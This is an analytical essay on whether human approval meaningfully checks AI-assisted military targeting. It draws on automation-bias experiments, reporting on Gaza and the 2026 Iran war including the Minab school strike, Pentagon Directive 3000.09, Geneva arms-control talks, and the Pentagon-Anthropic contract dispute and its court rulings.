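Critics of human approval usually expect *c* to be low because of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study closest to real targeting, found the opposite tendency. For the paper, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They planned to have people assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

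Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

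This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to software just because it is software. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated that assumption, mostly without testing it, until it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The reported result is weaker evidence that these people would stop a wrong strike, because it compares two sources of advice rather than good advice with bad. Somebody who is generally suspicious of AI will reject more of its wrong nominations and more of its right ones, so *c* and *r* both rise, and the approved list may be hardly more accurate than before. A preference for human analysts also does not mean that anybody scrutinised the analysts properly, and a reviewer could still approve too many strikes from both sources.

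The finding about detailed information is also hard to interpret. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explain the software's recommendation reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". Such explanations sound like the context Villar wants reviewers to have. But an explanation improves the review only if it makes wrong nominations look worse than right ones. If the explanation for nominating a man is that he often changes his phone number, a thoughtful officer might see how weak that evidence is, but another might find it more convincing than a bare score.

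### Resisting wrong advice

To measure whether people reject bad advice in particular, researchers have to know which advice is bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) used a simple task that made this possible. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had been to university, to make them more like the cadets.

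Everyone decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after they answered, an AI or a human analyst gave them advice that was right or wrong at random. They could then keep or change their answer. The table covers only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where all three features were visible and people could check the advice themselves.

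| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is a better measure of review, because the first includes rounds in which the AI was right and there was no bad advice to follow. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They resisted bad advice very well with only a few seconds to decide, which is some evidence against Santoro's distrust of last-minute overrides.

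Military training may have helped, though the study can't show that it did. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task. During practice they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. But the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered.

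Kahn and colleagues describe the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is shaky because they may have counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets' percentages come from 516 rounds, about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was included. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as averse. The researchers accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

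Automation bias presents a similar problem, because the study recorded it only when somebody changed their answer. A cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy one, and whose mistake the AI then reinforced, would not appear in the first two rows. That case could be more dangerous in a headquarters, because two opinions would seem to support the strike.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. Both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a description that didn't reflect any difference in accuracy. Kahn and colleagues see this response as well-judged trust, but it would be well judged only if the description were reliable. An army that exaggerated how well it had tested its software could probably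 expect its officers to believe it.

### Seeing for oneself

Trainee officers in Australia seem to have ignored the AI system altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe simulations they ran in 2024 with 81 trainees from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres away, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared, and could click a mouse to shoot. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

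Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated the output of AI object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

Some trainees badly needed help judging one set of clips, in which the stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. They did much worse when it was a camera. Dobos and colleagues don't give percentages, but if their model is an ordinary logistic one, a rough calculation for the clearer footage gives about 93 per cent correct decisions with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera. By that estimate, most trainees would have shot an unarmed person. A reviewer who relies on his own judgment of the footage won't stop a wrong strike if he makes the same mistake.

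The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the trainees ignored them. The study also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulated drone task that was made uncertain on purpose. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants often reversed their judgment.

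A plausible explanation for the difference is that some participants could check more easily than others. The cadets could compare the wings with a guide, and the Australians could watch the stranger's hands, but Holbrook's participants had much less information. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it's right, an officer who can watch live video of the truck beside the farmhouse will be more likely to reject a wrong label than one who has only a location and a score.

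The order may also matter. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, while an officer approving a strike usually sees the software's label first. An army could copy the experiment by having an analyst describe the truck before the software labels it. Few commanders would welcome this, presumably because it would take longer.

### Why reviewers may do worse in a war

These results are hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. RUSI describes claims that human checks lasted under a minute, and suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue were the causes. One of Abraham's sources said he spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's suggestions.

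The reports may be wrong, or may describe a stage before final approval. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the real issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The IDF raised a different objection in response to *NAZA*, a documentary the Guardian produced. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the people interviewed had all served in the first, with no access to the others.

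If that's true, somebody later may have caught what they missed. Suppose, in another invented example, that a second reviewer independently catches half of the 50 wrong targets the careful reviewer approved, leaving 25. If the second reviewer instead assumes that the first has already checked them, both reviewers approve all 50. Seven stages could therefore stop most wrong strikes or relatively few, depending on how often anybody checks again.

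The experiments and the reports could also both be right, because war changes several things at once.

A short time limit doesn't make review useless by itself, since twenty seconds is longer than the West Point cadets had. Whether the limit is long enough depends on how much the reviewer has to check. Comparing three features of an aircraft takes seconds, but finding out whether a man belongs to Hamas may take days. According to the Jerusalem Post, the IDF has acknowledged that people make more mistakes in a hurry. It was discussing the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when a vehicle carrying hostages and soldiers got stuck and the air force had minutes to protect them. The newspaper also says that in other cases the air force diverted missiles in flight because civilians had appeared, so late human intervention can also save lives.

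**The number of targets and the rarity of mistakes.** In the aircraft test, the advice was wrong about half the time. If nine out of ten nominations are right, a reviewer may see dozens of good ones in a row and stop looking closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software could therefore lower both *w* and *c*. Short experiments are unlikely to show how habit and tiredness build up over weeks. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, notes that most earlier work examined only brief interactions.

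The cadets looking at aircraft had no superior waiting for their answers. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could tell personnel to trust software more than it deserves, in which case the fault would lie with senior commanders rather than operator bias. Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the faster tempo meant commanders were themselves "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

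Rank might also make the Israeli participants less cautious about collateral damage in the field than they were in the experiment. In the experiment they had to decide for themselves how many civilian deaths would be too many, but in a war their superiors may already have set a number. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF never intends such a number to lead to automatic approval. But a junior officer would need some confidence to refuse a strike expected to kill fewer civilians than that.

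Refusing a strike in an experiment has no consequences. In a war, a truck that an officer spares may turn out to be a launcher and kill people he knows, and Malle's experiments suggest that the public might blame him more for stopping an approved strike than for letting it go ahead. Real deaths could also make him more careful than a cadet earning a tiny bonus in an international relations course. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and no ethical experiment could fully reproduce either.

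One strike in the 2026 war with Iran shows how these pressures might combine, though the evidence is incomplete. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the bombing of a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. It also reports that, according to American officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the school building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016 (Defense One, 2026). Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate each step.

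That conclusion is plausible, but the building's history doesn't prove it. A reviewer who checked only whether the building matched its entry in an outdated database would have approved the strike however long he took. To catch the error, he would have needed a recent picture, a reason to ask for one and enough time to look at it.

Reviewers also can't correct a choice that the software never shows them. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a crowded screen. The commander can still reject that building, but is unlikely to consider the others. None of the experiments tested this properly. Even in the aircraft test, where participants formed their own view first, the researchers had chosen which aircraft to show them.

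### When there are more targets to approve

Software has made the hypothetical increase from 1,000 nominations to 10,000 look small. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that AI helped the American military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. An opinion article published by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, repeats a remark by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but took one person two weeks in the Iran war.

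Assuming a 40-hour week, the older figure comes to roughly 50 to 100 hours per target. A person working 12 hours a day for two weeks has about ten minutes per target. Sankar's company makes Maven, so he has an interest in the comparison. He was also talking about preparing targets, not approving them. But analysts who spend days on a target learn things about it that they can tell the approving officer. If software does the work, the officer may have to find those things out himself or approve the strike without knowing them.

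Even if human reviewers stopped every unlawful strike, an army could still kill a great many civilians, because reviewers assess whether each target is lawful and not how many people the lawful strikes kill in total. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper problem than automation bias. In his Carnegie essay, he presents an argument he developed with Shany that armies don't have to attack every lawful target. They have often attacked fewer, he writes, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find or strike them all.

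Shereshevsky illustrates the change with a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army that attacks them all comes much closer to the most destruction the law allows, without necessarily breaking the law. If the reviewer in the invented example had made no mistakes, he would have approved 900 strikes from the shorter list and 9,000 from the longer one, and some of those strikes would have killed bystanders.

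Ben Daniel, who regards the war in Gaza as a genocide, makes a more accusatory version of this argument. He writes that the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, and that a human signature on each strike "tells us remarkably little" about the scale of the killing. He also thinks that political leaders wanted this scale from the start. According to an account he cites from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that the army bring down buildings.

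Ben Daniel takes this to show that AI supplied the targets the government was demanding. But it could also suggest that the bombing would have been very heavy without AI, since the prime minister was apparently willing to bomb without approved targets. Shereshevsky describes his argument as theoretical and says that only further research can show whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy less without such software.

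One remedy Shereshevsky and Shany consider is a stricter rule on collateral damage for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume a strike unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would give an officer firmer grounds to refuse than the present test, which prohibits a strike only if the expected harm is excessive. States would still have to agree on what makes a target valuable, and Shereshevsky sees a risk that the defending side would respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

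## What governments and companies promise about human approval

An army under pressure to strike faster can shorten or drop its reviews unless something obliges it to keep them. Governments and companies have made several promises about human approval, but most don't go as far as requiring a person to approve each strike, and whoever made them can usually withdraw them.

### The Pentagon's directive

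The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and only "lays out requirements". These include rigorous testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before troops receive the weapon. Human Rights Watch objected that this approach makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and buying such weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments tested how context changes opinion, worked at the Pentagon while the directive was being revised and defended its approach as "very responsible".

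In the case of the truck beside the farmhouse, the directive's exclusions may matter more than its best-known phrase. The Department of Defense exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Both the unarmed drone that filmed the truck and a program that only labels trucks and ranks targets seem to be exempt, because neither fires anything. The directive, including its testing rules, would then apply to the missile but not to the software that led the officer to fire it. The law of war would still apply to the strike.

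The department can also change the directive without asking Congress. A deputy secretary of defence signed the first version in 2012, and another reissued it in 2023.

### Nuclear weapons

The American commitment on nuclear weapons is much firmer. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that reach the president. The directive contains no equivalent commitment for the software that nominates trucks as targets.

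A later administration can replace the nuclear posture review, but Congress has given part of it some legal backing. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover the information behind that decision.

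Governments probably find it easier to promise human approval for nuclear launches than for ordinary strikes. A mistaken launch could kill millions, and a country with missile submarines can still retaliate if it waits, so speed is a weaker argument for automation. But a promise to keep a human "in the loop" doesn't specify how well that person must understand a warning or how long they should have to question it.

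### Bills in Congress

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the issue of human approval for conventional strikes to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) set out the issues for members. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon.

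A statute requiring human authorisation would bind the department whichever company supplied its software, and a new defence secretary could not withdraw it. But its effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. American policy already lets one approval cover a whole group of targets, and a commander could argue that permission to attack any launcher in a marked area is authorisation too. Requiring authorisation also doesn't give the person approving an attack time to think. The minimum decision window that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would provide that time.

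An earlier bill, from 2023, would have barred federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", a phrase American diplomats avoid. Because such bills have no force until they pass, the department still largely decides how much human judgment is appropriate for ordinary strikes.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The principles are not binding, and a state can accept this one while letting a machine choose each target, as long as some human remains responsible.

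The dispute over wording is partly about who decides whether a state has kept its promise. If a treaty required "meaningful" control, other governments could ask whether an operator understood an attack and could have stopped it. "Appropriate" judgment gives the state using the weapon more room to judge itself, because it can say that a commander's decision to launch was appropriate in the circumstances. Negotiators tried to compromise in a 2025 draft with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes both nouns, but "context-appropriate" restores most of the flexibility that supporters of "meaningful" wanted to remove.

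The treaty's members met on 16–20 November 2026 to consider the possible basis of a future instrument, as Travers (2026) described it in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

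But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

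States did agree to write something, and it could still become a binding protocol. Løvold expects any attempt to make it binding would be open to more delaying tactics at a later meeting. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Because the talks are about autonomous weapons, even a strong treaty might barely cover software that proposes targets to a human.

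### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic made its promise in contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of which is undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The defence department accepted those terms, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

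That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

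In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to support the use of AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets automatically, with humans out of the loop "entirely". He did not call them wrong in principle, and thought they might even "prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's AI is too unreliable to power them and that proper guardrails don't exist yet. He had offered to help the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, make the technology more reliable, but it had not accepted. His objection to mass domestic surveillance went further, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values even where the law allows it.

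Anthropic's limit on weapons therefore permits a lot. A weapon that a human watches and can stop doesn't seem to take humans out of the loop "entirely", although it would still count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The limit also allows software that nominates targets, however briefly an officer looks at them, which is why Villar objects to treating human authorisation as the main safeguard. Anthropic also couldn't enforce its terms, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

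According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the Pentagon and its supplier meant what they said, neither wanted these uses at the time. They disagreed about whether a supplier's contract should prohibit them.

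### The Pentagon's reasons

On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

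The department set out its formal case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. In his view, the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company that might alter or disable it during a war.

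Lin found little evidence for most of this. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The questioning turned out to be a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a supplier. Amodei had already told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

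The complaint about an approval role has more substance. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms. But if Michael's account is accurate, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a company during an attack, even if the company saw the call as a way to make its rule more flexible.

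The department's conduct weakened its case. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, denied the company a fair hearing and misused a law meant to guard against sabotage by an adversary. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She didn't question the department's right to buy AI from other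 companies.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military AI procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

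Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes the hearing in May, which already showed some of the majority's thinking. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every large language model. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

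On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. None of the rulings decides whether a human must approve lethal strikes.

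Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. In early March it gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Just after that period ended, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were still completing the move.

### What other companies accepted

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models before Anthropic's deadline.

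OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement and said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The part of the contract it published lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids, though it sounds close to Anthropic's limit. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack, the clause may forbid very little.

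OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and that it would keep its own safety software in place. Cloud-only use could make some autonomous uses impractical, particularly where an enemy jams communications, but a model in a distant data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working radio link. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing, but his criticism fits the published clause fairly well.

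Google's terms seem to fall between the two. Press reports in April 2026 said its classified agreement allowed use for any lawful government purpose, but also stated that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The agreement reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, the department would decide what oversight and control is appropriate, as it does under its own directive.

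### Who may set the limit

The administration bases its argument on democracy. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the case more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because those who set the terms of war should answer to the public.

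This is close to Asaro's view that citizens must be able to question whoever decides to kill in their name. Americans can't vote Amodei out as they can a president. Thayer's point about embedded suppliers is also serious. Anthropic was the first company to put an advanced model on the government's classified networks, and the department needed more than six months to replace it. Even a good limit is a poor substitute for a public rule if the supplier can drop or tighten it at will.

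Amodei answered that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic wasn't making them. He wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation and that the department was free to choose another supplier. In an earlier email to Michael, he had said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. A parachute maker that says its product is unsafe for very low jumps isn't deciding where paratroopers should land. But this comparison supports a warning better than a prohibition, because an army that has been warned can still choose to take the risk.

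Thayer, Amodei and Lin all accept that a company may refuse to sell and that the department may refuse to buy. The department could therefore have ended the contract and hired another company, which is roughly what it eventually did. Punishing the company as well needs a separate justification, and winning an election doesn't provide one. The democratic argument would also be stronger if Congress had decided how much human control lethal force requires. Because it hasn't, "any lawful use" mostly leaves that question to a policy that the department wrote and can rewrite. Polls found that more Americans sided with the company than with the government, but public support doesn't give a company authority over a war.

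### One strike under six promises

Suppose a commander spends an hour studying the area around the farmhouse and authorises attacks on any rocket launcher there until nightfall. An AI model identifies the truck as a launcher and directs a drone to destroy it. Nobody approves that particular attack or watches it happen. Assume each company's promise applies to its own model.

| Promise | Whom it binds now | Does the strike keep it? |
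|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department, which can rewrite it | Probably, if the weapon passed its tests and reviews |
| "All lawful uses" | The department and suppliers that accepted it | Yes, if the strike is lawful |
| OpenAI's published clause | The department and OpenAI | Probably, if the directive allows the strike |
| Anthropic's limit | Military users who accepted its terms | No |
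| The AI Guardrails Act | Nobody unless it passes | Only if permission for the whole area counts as authorisation |
| Meaningful human control, as the robot arms control committee defines it | Nobody, because states have not adopted it | No |

If the commander skips the hour of study, and an officer who has seen only the label "launcher" taps "approve" after three seconds, the strike complies with Anthropic's limit and probably satisfies the bill, but it still fails the committee's test. Anthropic's terms would therefore allow this strike, even though they would forbid the one that followed an hour of study.

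## Can the public see that a human decided?

People outside a headquarters cannot tell from a strike's aftermath whether an officer spent an hour or three seconds reviewing it before approving it. In both cases, a spokesman can say that an officer authorised the attack. Approval can make people trust a strike only if they hear about the approval and believe the account. Usually, only those who carried out the strike can give them that account.

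Satellite images, phone videos and missile fragments may show outsiders what hit a building and who fired it, and local groups can name the dead. But armies rarely disclose who approved a strike, how long that person spent on the decision, what was on their screen, or how often they had refused to approve one. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from leaks, such as Israeli officers' accounts of the AI system Lavender, and readers can seldom check what an anonymous source says.

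Official assurances tend to be much more general. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video about the war with Iran that AI was helping his forces sift data in seconds, but "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, and his assurance covered all of them without giving anyone a way to check whether a human had made the decision in any particular case. He also told a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

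### The school in Minab

One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least one American missile hit it on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Boys and girls studied there in separate rooms, though many reports called it a girls' school. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and thinks the full toll may be as high as 168, the figure Iranian state media gave.

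Outsiders worked out who was responsible long before the American government came close to admitting it. On 7 March Donald Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran". According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said the next day that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Iran has no Tomahawks. In May Cooper told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", but also that he didn't think it was the United States.

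In September a United Nations fact-finding mission went further, concluding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective. It interviewed 73 people, studied satellite images and video, and applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. In June it asked the American government for information and meetings but got no answer, and the State Department later dismissed its report as not credible.

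### What is known about AI's part

Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on a common kind of human error. They said Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but doesn't directly create targets.

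Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives the fullest version of this account. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists years before a war. They said the Revolutionary Guard compound beside the school had probably been on such a list, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

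This is credible, but much of it describes what normally happens. His sources said that reviewers "would have" looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and that anything odd would usually have gone to image-comparison software. They didn't know whether anybody had asked for that here. Officials also had an interest in clearing a system they relied on every day. On the other side, Klare reported Maven's part in the campaign as a whole, which is not evidence about this particular building.

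A different account appeared in October, when Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon's unpublished report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Crust News is a small partisan site summarising Bloomberg's description of the report, so the wording may not be exact.

Both accounts could be true. Analysts could have put the building on the list long ago without AI, and planners in February could have trusted software that ranked it highly or did not flag it as a problem. In that case, people chose the target and also relied too much on a machine. But "overreliance" could instead mean, for example, that commanders left too few analysts to check the list because they expected software to do it. Only the report, or the records behind it, could show which happened.

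### Who approved the strike

Accounts of the human decision are just as incomplete. In March one person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been an approved target, identified as a factory. A second knew of an arms depot nearby that was on the target list, but wasn't sure whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A third said there had been "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the list. The UN mission's later finding makes a stray missile unlikely, but it doesn't show what the planners thought they were hitting.

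In July an American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The information hadn't reached the people who develop targets. A former Pentagon official blamed staff cuts under Pete Hegseth, who had shrunk an office that was updating the lists of places not to be bombed. Wes Bryant, who had worked in that office, said its staff knew the lists were out of date.

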